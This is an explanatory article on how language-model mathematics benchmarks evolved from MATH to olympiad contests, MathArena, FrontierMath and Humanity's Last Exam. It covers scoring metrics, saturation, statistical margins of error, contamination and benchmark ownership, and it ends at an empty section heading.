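# The harder mathematics benchmarks that replaced MATH

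## How MATH stopped telling models apart, and what replaced it from 2023 to 2025

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021) introduced MATH, a benchmark for scoring and comparing language models on a fixed set of 12,500 problems with known answers, taken from American high-school mathematics competitions. For roughly three years it was the main test of these models' mathematical ability. In the second half of 2024, the best models began to answer nearly all of the problems correctly. High scores then showed very little about which model was better, so developers moved to harder tests. Some of these use problems from olympiads and other contests, while others use problems that mathematicians wrote for the purpose.

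### What MATH contains

The problems in MATH come from decades of math competitions, including the AMC 10 and AMC 12, which are large multiple-choice contests, and the AIME, the harder exam that follows them. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside 7,500 problems for training and 5,000 for testing. They sorted them into seven subjects (prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, precalculus, geometry, number theory, and counting and probability) and five levels of difficulty, where the opening problems of an AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1 and AIME problems are level 5.

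In one of their sample problems, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble, plus three identical yellow ones, and the task is to count the different pairs he can pick. He can pick two yellow marbles in one way. He can pick two different colours out of the four in six ways, so the answer is 7.

A marking program compares only the final answer, which the model must place in a box, with the answer key, and ignores the reasoning before it. The two answers must match exactly, except that the program ignores spaces, accepts answers with or without units, and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. MATH therefore consists of final-answer problems rather than proof problems, which require someone to check a written argument step by step. Marking final answers takes little effort or judgement, and most of MATH's successors kept this method.

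For comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the test problems to each of six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. The one who disliked mathematics got 8 right. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) got 18 right and missed the other two through small arithmetic errors. Twenty problems is a tiny sample, so that 90% score is a rough guide to expert performance, not an upper limit.

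### From under 7% to 94.8%

The first language models tested on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated the trend and calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. The largest model they tested, GPT-3, had 175 billion. They concluded, correctly, that progress would take new methods. They also found that models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering than when they answered at once, which looks odd in hindsight.

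Two years later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) reported a score of 78.2%. A version of GPT-4 with extra training on mathematics produced up to 1,860 solutions to each problem. A second model, trained on human judgements of individual steps, picked the solution it rated highest, and only that one counted. This differs greatly from getting 78% of problems right on the first try, and the literature uses several terms to distinguish such scores.

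Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves with one attempt each, often averaged over several runs because results vary. Pass@N is the share it solves at least once in N attempts. The consensus score is the share for which its most common answer across many attempts is correct. If a model tries a problem three times, gets it right once, and gives the same wrong answer the other two times, the problem adds a third of a point to its average pass@1, a full point to pass@3 and nothing to the consensus score. The measure used can affect a score more than the model does. In *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 averaged 26.4% over three attempts on a hard set of new problems but solved 40.9% of them at least once.

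Lightman and colleagues also created the version of MATH that most later reports use, as a by-product of wanting more training problems than the original 7,500. They moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into their training data and tested on the remaining 500, now known as MATH-500. They had picked these 500 uniformly at random, and showed that the mix of subjects and difficulty matched the full test. They also published their training data, which includes solutions to former test problems, so a developer who trains on it and then reports a score on all 5,000 is partly testing the model on problems from its training data.

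Scores for single attempts took longer to rise. In *simple-evals*, OpenAI's public repository of test code and results, they run from 53.2% for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, through 64.3% for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, to 76.6% for GPT-4o in May 2024.

The next advance came from reasoning models, which are further trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the first widely known reasoning model. Its pass@1 score on MATH was 94.8%, compared with 85.5% for an early release called o1-preview and 60.3% for GPT-4o. Writing out steps, which had hurt the performance of models in 2021, now produced most of the gain. Ordinary models could benefit too. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training an older DeepSeek model on working from the company's reasoning model R1 raised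 its MATH-500 score from 74.6% to 83.2% and doubled its average response length.

GPT-4o's result in OpenAI's table is puzzling because the model scored 76.6% in May and 60.3% in September.

The set of problems could explain part of the 16-point drop, but not all of it. OpenAI says it tests models from o1 onward on MATH-500 and earlier models on the older version of the test. It lists o1-preview at the same 85.5%, which ties the September figures to the subset. However, *Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Aydin, Karaarslan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a comparison by DeepSeek in which the May version of GPT-4o gets 74.6% on MATH-500. The version of the model does not seem to be enough to explain the drop either, since the lowest score among the three GPT-4o versions in OpenAI's own list is 68.5%. The remaining explanations are the prompt and the way the marking program reads the answer.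 Either could be responsible, and the published figures do not settle which. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 was real but probably smaller than the 34 points in the announcement. Measured from 76.6%, it was 18 points.

### What a point is worth near the top

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that recent models did so well on MATH and GSM8K that these were "no longer effective at differentiating models". GSM8K, a 2021 collection of grade-school word problems, is easier than MATH, and models had neared the maximum score on it earlier. CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, lists GPT-3 at 8% on GSM8K, Google's PaLM at 58% and GPT-4 at 92%.

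A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

A model that scores 95% on MATH-500 misses 25 problems. If the 500 problems are a random sample of similar problems, the standard error of the score is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500), or about one percentage point, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 93% to 97%. A one-point lead, which is five problems, could therefore easily be due to chance. Comparing two models' results problem by problem helps only a little. If 15 problems are solved by just one of the two models, and the leader solves ten of those, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 30% of the time.

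Yet the noise was there all along. At a score of 50%, the standard error on 500 problems is even larger, about 2.2 points. An error of that size mattered little when leading models stood ten or twenty points apart, but the gaps shrank. By the time the testing company Vals AI retired its own 500-problem version, *MATH 500*, the top three models had solved 482, 481 and 480 problems, for scores of 96.4%, 96.2% and 96.0%.

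Models lose some points for reasons that have nothing to do with mathematics. A correct answer can be marked wrong because the answer key is wrong or because the marking program doesn't recognise the answer's form. *MATH Level 5*, a version of the test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives no credit if the last line of a response departs from the required format. Other responses can be marked by comparing strings, by using algebra software to detect equivalent expressions, or by using a judge model, a language model that checks whether the answer matches the key. Vals AI switched to the marking code that came with MATH-500 after finding it much more reliable than the code from the original MATH paper. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of the keys are wrong and that the program rejects correct answers to another 1% of problems because of their form. Then ten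 of the 25 apparent mistakes of a model that scores 95% on MATH-500 are not mistakes, and a rival could gain a full percentage point by formatting its answers better.

Models still make some genuine errors. In an example shown by Vals AI, a model had to add 1/cos² 10°, 1/sin² 20° and 1/sin² 40°. It correctly rewrote the sum as 3 plus three other terms, which it calculated as about 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031. These add up to about 9, but the model got 8, so it answered 11 instead of 12.

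Differences in test set-up outweigh all of this. OpenAI's two figures for o1 are 94.8% and 96.4%, while Vals AI measured 90.4%. DeepSeek reported 90.2% for DeepSeek-V3, while Vals AI measured 80.4%. The developer's figure is not always higher, since GPT-4.1 scored five points better in the outside test than in OpenAI's. Vals AI drew its own sample of 500 problems, which explains a little of the disagreement but not a ten-point gap. Ranking two models by the MATH scores in each company's announcement therefore mostly compares test procedures.

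MATH scores are also in doubt because of contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or answers in a model's training data. MATH's problems have been on public websites for years. Lightman and colleagues tried to filter them out of their training data but said they could not strongly guarantee success, because people also post reworded versions that a text search will miss. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered 279 of the level-5 problems so that the familiar method would no longer work, and the score of o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, fell by about 16 points. Some of that fall may be because the new problems are harder. But the paper also found models applying a method they had learned to problems it no longer fitted, which is a subtler failure than repeating a memorized answer.

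Models with near-perfect MATH scores still had mathematics to learn. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest setting, scored 97.9% on MATH-500 but 31.2% on the harder half of an olympiad-level set described in *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (2025).

### What developers reported instead

The table lists the mathematics tests that developers highlighted when announcing some of the main models of the period, with scores only for GSM8K and MATH.

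| Date | Model | Mathematics tests in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | GSM8K (92%), with school exams such as the SAT |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | MATH (76.6%) |
| September 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | AIME 2024; MATH (94.8%) in the appendix |
| December 2024 | o3, first announcement (OpenAI) | AIME 2024, FrontierMath |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | MATH-500 (90.2%), AIME 2024, a 2024 Chinese olympiad |
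| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | AIME 2024, AIME 2025 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | AIME 2025, FrontierMath |

In September 2024, OpenAI moved MATH to the back of its post and led with the AIME, which again showed a wide gap between models, with GPT-4o solving 12% of the problems and o1 74%. MATH already included AIME problems at its highest difficulty level, so OpenAI was in effect testing models on new problems of the hardest kind in MATH. Epoch AI similarly ran only the 1,324 level-5 problems from the MATH test set, reasoning that models had not yet saturated those. This subset remained useful for a while, but Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* page shows that model at 51% on it and the best model to date at 98%.

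The AIME did not remain the leading benchmark for long either. Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes the benchmark shifting from the AIME to the USA Mathematical Olympiad. An OpenAI model's gold-medal performance at the IMO prompted the interview.

### Two ways to build a successor

One way to build a harder test than MATH is to use harder problems from human contests. These problems come with official answers, thousands of strong students have already tried them, and new ones appear every year at no cost to the tester. A late-2024 slide presentation of *OlympicArena*, a benchmark drawn from 62 competitions in seven subjects, argued that GPT-4o's 76.6% on MATH showed the old problems were no longer difficult, and that olympiad problems would be. For FrontierMath and the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam,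 a broad test of expert knowledge, the makers instead paid experts to write previously unpublished problems at levels no school contest reaches.

The approaches differ first in their exposure to leaks. Contest problems go online as soon as the contest ends, so they are clean only for models that were finished before then. Newly written problems can stay secret, but Son and colleagues point out that a benchmark behind access controls gives up transparency and reproducibility, and outsiders then have to trust whoever holds the answers. It matters a good deal who else has seen the answers, especially if a developer of the models under test is paying for the benchmark.

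Small size is another weakness. A single AIME has 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven percentage points. Writing new problems is slow and expensive. Son and colleagues set aside $260,000 for contributors and paid up to $3,623 for a single question. They also had to correct 87 items, which suggests that new problems need the kind of checking that a contest gets automatically from its thousands of entrants.

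The two approaches mostly share a weakness of MATH that Lightman and colleagues warned about in 2023: marking by final answer gives full credit to a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning. Harder problems do not remove this weakness, and fewer people can spot the faulty reasoning in them.

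## Harder problems from human contests: OlympiadBench, Omni-MATH, AIME and MathArena

MATH's problems came from school contests, so harder contests were the obvious replacement. *MathArena* (2025) makes the fullest case for them. It describes a project that tests models on competitions soon after organisers publish the problems. Organisers vet every problem for originality, so benchmark makers don't have to. The problems are free, and the project spent only about $2,000 on model fees to test 30 models. Anyone can read the problems and each model's answers, whereas outsiders have to take scores on private benchmarks largely on trust. Students also take the same contests, so models' scores can be compared with theirs. On the 2025 AIME, the mark for the top 1% of students was 84.4%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 89.2%.

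### Large collections of old problems

The first benchmarks of this kind used past contests, which supplied many problems but no new ones. *OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,476 problems, 6,142 in mathematics and 2,334 in physics. Despite its name, only a third of them come from competitions, and the rest come from the Chinese college entrance exam and its mock papers. Three-quarters are in Chinese, 57% include an image, and 21% ask for a proof. The best model at launch was GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. It scored 17.97% overall, with 21.70% in mathematics and 10.74% in physics. These scores exclude the proofs, which no program could mark. He and colleagues checked GPT-4V's proofs for a sample of 81 Chinese competition problems by hand and found six correct.

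A score of 17.97% on such a mixture is hard to interpret. A model can fail because it misreads a diagram or lacks some physics, and neither is much evidence about its mathematical ability. Later papers therefore tend to use only the 674 English, text-only competition problems in mathematics that have a final answer, which make up 8% of the benchmark. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) draws its problems from this subset and omits the proofs because they have no final answer.

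GPT-4V scored 28.93% on the text-only English competition problems, 11 points above its headline result of 17.97%, so scores from these later papers can't be compared with the headline result to measure progress. The subset is probably also easier than its "olympiad" label suggests. Most IMO problems ask for proofs, so many of the 674 problems must come from the two big short-answer sources, the American Regions Mathematics League and Canada's Euclid contest.

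For *Omni-MATH*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) collected only mathematics problems in text. They began with nearly 30,000 problems and kept 4,428. Of these, 3,242 came from official contest pages. The rest came from Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a website for contest mathematics, with 298 from its wiki and 888 from its forum.

The forum needed the most care, because users post their own solutions there and some are wrong. Gao and colleagues kept a forum problem only if they could extract answers from at least three users and all of them agreed. This requirement and some formatting rules cut 17,502 forum problems to 1,100. Four annotators then checked these, two to a problem, and removed another 212. In a final sample of 150, 97.3% of the answers were right, which suggests that about two dozen of the 888 remaining forum problems still have wrong answers.

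Every problem also has a difficulty rating on a scale up to 10. AoPS publishes ratings for the well-known contests, and GPT-4o estimated the others from rated examples. The table shows accuracy at launch, in per cent, for four of the 15 models Gao and colleagues tested.

| Model | All problems | Rated 1–3 | Rated 3–5 | Rated 5–7 | Rated 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 60.54 | 82 | 63 | 49 | 43 |
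| o1-preview | 52.55 | 80 | 51 | 42 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 36.20 | 71 | 31 | 28 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 30.49 | 68 | 25 | 22 | 16 |

The gap between o1-mini and GPT-4o is only 14 points on the easiest problems, rated 1 to 3, but 38 points on those rated 3 to 5. The scores for the two o1 models are probably too low, because Gao and colleagues capped the models' output at 4,096 tokens (word fragments), and a reasoning model can use that up before it reaches an answer. However, the ratings describe the contest task, which at the top of the scale is usually a full proof, while Omni-MATH marks only the answer. The 43% in the last column therefore does not mean that o1-mini could have written acceptable solutions to 43% of olympiad problems.

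Omni-MATH soon proved useful for checking model rankings from smaller tests. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) ran several reasoning models on both Omni-MATH and the AIME. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini led on the AIME, but DeepSeek's R1 came first on Omni-MATH.

In 2026 researchers still use OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, mainly to compare methods. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* used Omni-MATH because the models it tested were close to the maximum score on GSM8K. It dropped problems that a program cannot grade, such as those whose answer describes a family of numbers, so its scores are not comparable with the scores published at launch. The same is true of scores on the OlympiadBench subset.

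Leaks are a bigger worry for collections like these. Gao and colleagues tested whether models could continue the text of a problem and its solution word for word. The worst case, a Qwen model, did so on 31 problems, or 0.7%. This check detects only verbatim recall, and it was run on the models of 2024. Omni-MATH has since been used for training. In *When2Think*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on DeepScaleR, a public set of about 40,000 competition problems that includes Omni-MATH. Several of the models they compare it with trained on the same set. They sensibly tested on other benchmarks. If a model was trained on DeepScaleR, its Omni-MATH score is weak evidence of how well it solves new problems.

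### The AIME, and what a score on it means

In their announcements, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek mostly used the AIME instead of these collections. The exam has two papers a year with 15 problems each, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program can easily mark the answers because it never has to decide whether two formulas are equivalent, and a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. The AIME is also a qualifier for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which gives its scores a familiar reference point. In 2024 it still separated the leading models, while MATH no longer did.

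The results that OpenAI published for o1 on AIME 2024 show how much depends on the scoring method:

- With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74%, or 11.1 problems out of 15.
- When OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, the score was 83%, or 12.5 problems.
- When a trained scoring function chose the best of 1,000 attempts, it was 93%, or 13.9 problems.

Consensus voting helps because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. A model that finds the right answer in only 40% of its attempts still gets full credit for the problem if its wrong answers are spread over many different numbers. Voting helps little when a model rarely finds the right answer. GPT-4o's score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

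The third method is stricter than pass@1000 because the scoring function had to pick one answer without seeing the answer key. The 93% is therefore a legitimate result for the whole system, but it doesn't measure how accurate o1 is when a user asks it once. OpenAI used this figure to compare o1 with students who had one attempt each, writing that 13.9 would place it among the top 500 in the United States.

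### Leaked papers and fresh ones

AIME 2024 had been online for months by the time most reasoning models came out. To find out whether this had inflated scores, *MathArena* compared each model's results on the 2024 and 2025 exams. Because one year's exam may be easier than the other's, the paper used students' scores to account for differences in difficulty. In a hypothetical example, a student at the 90th percentile solves 55% of the problems in 2024 and 50% in 2025. A model that scored 50% in 2025 should then score about 55% in 2024 if it had seen neither exam. Repeating this for every percentile gives a line showing the 2024 score expected for each 2025 score.

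Most models beat their expected scores on AIME 2024 by 10% to 20%. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, beat its expected score by nearly 60%. It had solved a third of the 2025 problems, so it solved nearly all of the 2024 ones if the 60% means percentage points, or about half if it means a relative gain. The same comparison for HMMT, a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT, showed a much smaller gap. *MathArena* suggests that HMMT is less prominent and so less likely to be in training data.

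The remedy is to test models as soon as a contest's problems are released. In 2025, MathArena did this with 149 problems from the AIME, HMMT, two other university-run contests (BRUMO and SMT) and the USAMO. Its public leaderboard flags any model released after the contest. All the contests except the USAMO require final answers, and across those four, which have 143 problems, o3 averaged 87.6%, OpenAI's o4-mini 87.4% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 86.2%. All three models beat the top 1% of students on the AIME, HMMT and SMT, but did far worse on the USAMO's proofs.

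Using one tester for every model also removes many of the set-up differences that made MATH scores hard to compare. The project runs each model four times per problem with the settings its developer recommends. A program converts the answers to symbolic form and compares them with the key, a judge model independently does the same, and a person reviews any disagreement. The results can still be unfair. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the project's follow-up paper, Google's Gemini 3 Flash at first scored well below Google's own figures because the prompt included the phrase "think step by step", which made the model stop reasoning too early.

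The problems in a new contest are not always new, either. Using an AI search tool, *MathArena* found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online, and of one HMMT problem. For the first AIME problem, it found a Quora question asking for the bases *b* in which *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7. The eight were mostly easy problems that strong models would have solved anyway, so *MathArena* concludes that they did not affect the overall results. That is plausible for the leading models but less so for weak ones, which get most of their points from easy problems.

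Contest problems also stay new for only a short time. To compare a model released in June fairly with an older one, testers have to wait for the next contest.

### How much thirty problems can show

New contest problems come in small batches, so scores on them are noisy. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* problems correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 90% correct, this is about 11 percentage points on the 30 problems of a year's AIME, and 0.8 on the 5,000 test problems of MATH. A model that scores 90% on one year's AIME could therefore plausibly average only 80% over many similar problems.

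*MathArena* reports much smaller margins, such as 2.7 points for o3's average of 87.56%. The formula gives that margin if *n* is 572, which is 143 problems times four runs, but gives 5.4 points if *n* is 143. The paper describes *n* as the number of questions, but its figures fit the number of answers, and *Beyond Benchmarks* states that the project counts model solutions.

Whether this is right depends on what the margin is supposed to cover. Two kinds of luck affect a score. A model may solve a given problem on one attempt and miss it on the next, and the contest may happen to contain problems that suit the model. More runs average out the first kind but do nothing about the second. With *k* runs on each of *n* problems, the variance of the average score is

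V/*n* + W/(*kn*),

where V measures how much the model's success rate varies from problem to problem, and W how much its results vary between attempts at the same problem. V and W add up to *p*(1 − *p*). If every problem were equally hard for o3, V would be zero, four runs would be as good as four times as many problems, and the margin of 2.7 would be correct. If o3 always solved some problems and never solved the others, W would be zero, the extra runs would add nothing, and the margin would be 5.4. The truth for o3 is somewhere in between.

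*Beyond Benchmarks* tests its margins by simulating 1,000 repeats of each evaluation, and finds that 95% intervals contain the true score about 96% of the time. But the simulation keeps the problems fixed, so it shows that the margins are right for a model retaking the same exam, which is rarely what a reader wants to know about. In an extreme example from Shim and colleagues, their model scored 40.0% on AIME 2025 with a spread of 0.0 over five runs, so it solved 12 of the 30 problems every time. For a different set of 30 problems, the margin on that 40% would still be about 18 points.

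Comparisons between models are more reliable, because a hard exam lowers every model's score. *MathArena* tests each pair by randomly swapping the two models' results and counting how often a gap as large as the real one appears. This test could not rank o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro against each other, but it separated all three from the rest. The rankings from the AIME, HMMT and SMT also agreed closely, with correlations above 0.97, but most of the order was easy to get right because the models' averages across the four contests ranged from about 51% to 88%. The order at the top still varied, with o3 first on BRUMO and third on HMMT.

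The noise also affects the contamination finding. When a model scores around 80% on two exams of 30 problems each, the margin of error on the difference can be as much as 20 points. Most models showed the same excess, but this adds little support because they were all tested on the same two exams, and the 2024 problems may just have suited language models better than students. The smaller gap on HMMT and the size of QwQ-32B-Preview's lead over the other models make leaks the better explanation, but the typical excess of 10% to 20% is a rough estimate.

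As models improved, even fewer problems remained hard. Epoch AI put the 2025 contest problems on a single difficulty scale and found that several models scored above 95% on everything rated 5 or lower, which covers the first 13 problems of each AIME paper. That left four hard problems, the last two of each paper. GPT-5 had the best score on those, 69%, and solved each of them at least once in four attempts.

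### Contest tests in 2026

*MathArena* warned in 2025 that final-answer contests might be saturated by 2026, and they were. *Beyond Benchmarks*, from May 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT, which on the AIME means about four wrong answers in 120. The paper concludes that these contests no longer distinguish the leading models and are now mainly useful for testing smaller models and new training methods. Shim and colleagues, for example, used AIME 2024 to test their training, which raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@3 score from 46% to 56%. Developers also still report AIME scores. The *A.X K2 Technical Report*, published in August 2026 on a model from the Korean company SKT, lists AIME 2026 scores averaged over eight runs.

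The SKT report also uses Apex, the MathArena project's attempt to get more use out of final-answer contests. Apex contains 12 problems from 2025 competitions that four leading models, including GPT-5, failed on all four attempts. A companion set, Apex Shortlist, has 48 somewhat easier problems. Choosing problems because models fail them also selects problems with mistakes in them. Apex had 24 problems at a late stage, and half were removed after closer checking. By May 2026 the best scores were 80% on Apex and 94% on the Shortlist, though the margin of error on the Apex score is over 20 points because the set has only 12 problems.

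Other researchers have moved to harder contests. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) introduces AOBench, a set of 35 problems from 2026 olympiads and national team selection tests. A panel of IMO medallists chose the problems before any model was tested. AOBench leaves out geometry because models solve these problems with pages of algebra that people cannot practically check.

There is not much room left above that level. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), from October, describes a system that solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO, with proofs verified by the checking program Lean. The system also solved all six using the open-weight model Kimi-K3. It relied on an elaborate workflow of solving and reviewing over several sessions rather than a single attempt by a model, but the IMO is the hardest of the major school contests. New contests every year can supply problems that have not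 leaked, but they cannot keep up with improving models, because organisers set the problems for teenagers with a few hours to solve them, and next year's will be about as hard as this year's.

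## New problems written by experts: FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

Experts can test AI models with new problems far harder than those in contests, and no model can have memorised the problems while they stay unpublished.

According to the olympiad coach Evan Chen, a good olympiad problem requires a creative idea, takes little work once the idea is found, and uses no specialised theory. He says FrontierMath problems also require a creative idea, but may involve heavy computation and specialist knowledge.

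### What FrontierMath contains

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024. According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), over 70 mathematicians worked on it. The base set, Tiers 1–3, had 300 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page describes them as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that professors and postdocs wrote as short research projects. Epoch AI estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest ones take several days.

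Every FrontierMath problem must have an answer that a program can check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula. Epoch AI also requires the chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics to be under 1%, so many answers are very large numbers.

Scientific American reported that the best models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath's problems at launch. *MathArena* objects that a test this hard provides little information about weaker models, and in late 2024 that applied to every model.

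Few human results exist to compare with these scores. For Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about forty strong undergraduates and subject experts worked in eight teams at MIT on 23 of the questions, with internet access and four and a half hours. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team but solved fewer questions than the eight teams did between them. This is a much rougher human baseline than students' AIME results, and few of the participants can have been specialists in any given question's field.

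### One problem from start to finish

In one public sample problem, the solver must find a polynomial *p* of degree 19 and give its value at *x* = 19. The equation *p*(*x*) = *p*(*y*) always holds along the line *x* = *y*, and for most polynomials the other solutions form a single curve. For this polynomial, the full set of solutions must split into at least three separate pieces, not all of them straight lines. The polynomial must also have real coefficients, only odd powers of *x*, a leading coefficient of 1 and a coefficient of −19 on *x* itself. Only one polynomial meets all these conditions.

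Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page describes a prompt that lets the model reason at length, run Python code and submit an answer when it is confident. For this problem, a model might recall the Chebyshev polynomials, which come from the formulas for cosines of multiple angles and have the required property. It could then rescale the degree-19 polynomial and use Python to check that the solutions split. Each run of the code can last up to 30 seconds, and nothing carries over from one run to the next.

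Everything the model reads and writes counts towards a limit of 1,000,000 tokens. At 660,000 it has to submit in its next message, and it gets no credit if it passes the limit without submitting.

The model submits a Python function, answer(), that takes no input and returns the result. For the sample problem, the function could be a few lines long. It would start with 2 and 19, then repeatedly multiply the latest number by 19 and subtract the one before it. This gives 359, then 6,802, and after 18 steps 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179. A marking program runs the function, again for at most 30 seconds, compares the result with the answer key and awards one point or none. Nobody will guess a 25-digit number, but the model never has to prove that its polynomial is the only one that fits.

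### Humanity's Last Exam and its filter

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. Mathematics accounts for 41% of them, or about 1,000 questions, over three times as many as FrontierMath has. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that the questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. They competed for a $500,000 prize pool, which paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

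Before anyone could submit a question to Humanity's Last Exam, a program tested it on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

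Reviewers with graduate degrees in the field then helped contributors improve the questions, which left about 6,000 candidates. In a second round, organisers and experts picked the final set. The reviewers did not have to check each solution in full, and the next section covers the errors they missed, along with wrong answer keys.

The filter guarantees low scores at launch. GPT-4o got 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0% on questions selected partly because these four models had failed them. They scored above zero because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 1,000 questions. It fails about 900 on the first attempt, and if those go into the test, it solves about 90 of them on the second. A launch score of a few per cent therefore partly measures luck, and *Humanity's Last Exam* warns against reading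 much into small changes near zero.

The questions were also hard for models that were not used in the filter. DeepSeek's R1 scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, and Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out later, scored 7.8% on the full set. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 21.6% and GPT-5 25.3%. The filter made the starting point artificially low, but scores soon rose.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement listed scores on Humanity's Last Exam of 57.2% for the new model and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Both models could use tools, so these scores are not directly comparable with the launch scores. They are also poor evidence about mathematics, since 59% of the questions are on other subjects. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, the same table puts GPT-6 Astra almost ten points ahead. Using Humanity's Last Exam as a mathematics test requires the score on its mathematics questions alone,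 which OpenAI's table, like most headline figures, doesn't provide.

### Who has the answers

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. It commissioned 300 problems and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI has the statements and solutions for all but a 50-problem holdout set, for which it gets only the statements.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the sponsor, and got that permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 and its record FrontierMath score in December 2024. The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch AI concedes that it should have done so more systematically. *Thinking Machines* adds that the ban on training with the problems was a verbal agreement.

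*MathArena* objects that private scores are hard to check, that the makers can give some organisations access and not others, and that few groups can afford to build such a test. Epoch AI responds that it approached several funders before partnering with OpenAI, that it is free to test any company's model and publish the result, and that scores can be checked on a holdout set whose solutions no developer has.

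The defence is only partly convincing. Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else, so it can't decide on its own to give Google or Anthropic equal access. A developer can also benefit from a benchmark without training on it, by choosing between versions of a model or adjusting settings based on which does better on the problems.

Scores on the holdout set provide some evidence about whether any of this happened. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI now has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. In Tier 4 it has 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and has not seen the other 20 at all. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro did as follows:

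| | Solutions OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems, the margin of error on the ten-point gap in Tiers 1–3 is about 15 points, so the result is as consistent with a 20-point advantage as with none. The Tier 4 result is more reassuring, because a model that had memorised solutions should do better on the problems OpenAI holds, and this one did worse. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, showed the same tendency in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* comparison of October 2025, where it solved eight problems across two runs, five of them from the held-out 20. However, those 20 may be easier. Checking whether models from other companies have the same gap would be a better test.

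Epoch AI can at least test other companies' systems without handing over the problems in advance. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a blind test of a Google system in which Epoch AI's staff typed in the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers. The developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them.

All 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam are online, so *MathArena* is mostly wrong to list it among the private benchmarks. The organisers do keep a separate private set to detect models that have overfitted to the public one. Publishing the questions lets outsiders reproduce the scores, but it gives up the main advantage of new problems, because developers of later models could have used them. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI therefore list models released after the exam separately.

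Even if a problem is kept secret, its solution may already be in the literature. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Epoch AI allows models to look up papers, so this was not cheating, but the problem was easier than its author thought.

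### Two scores for o3

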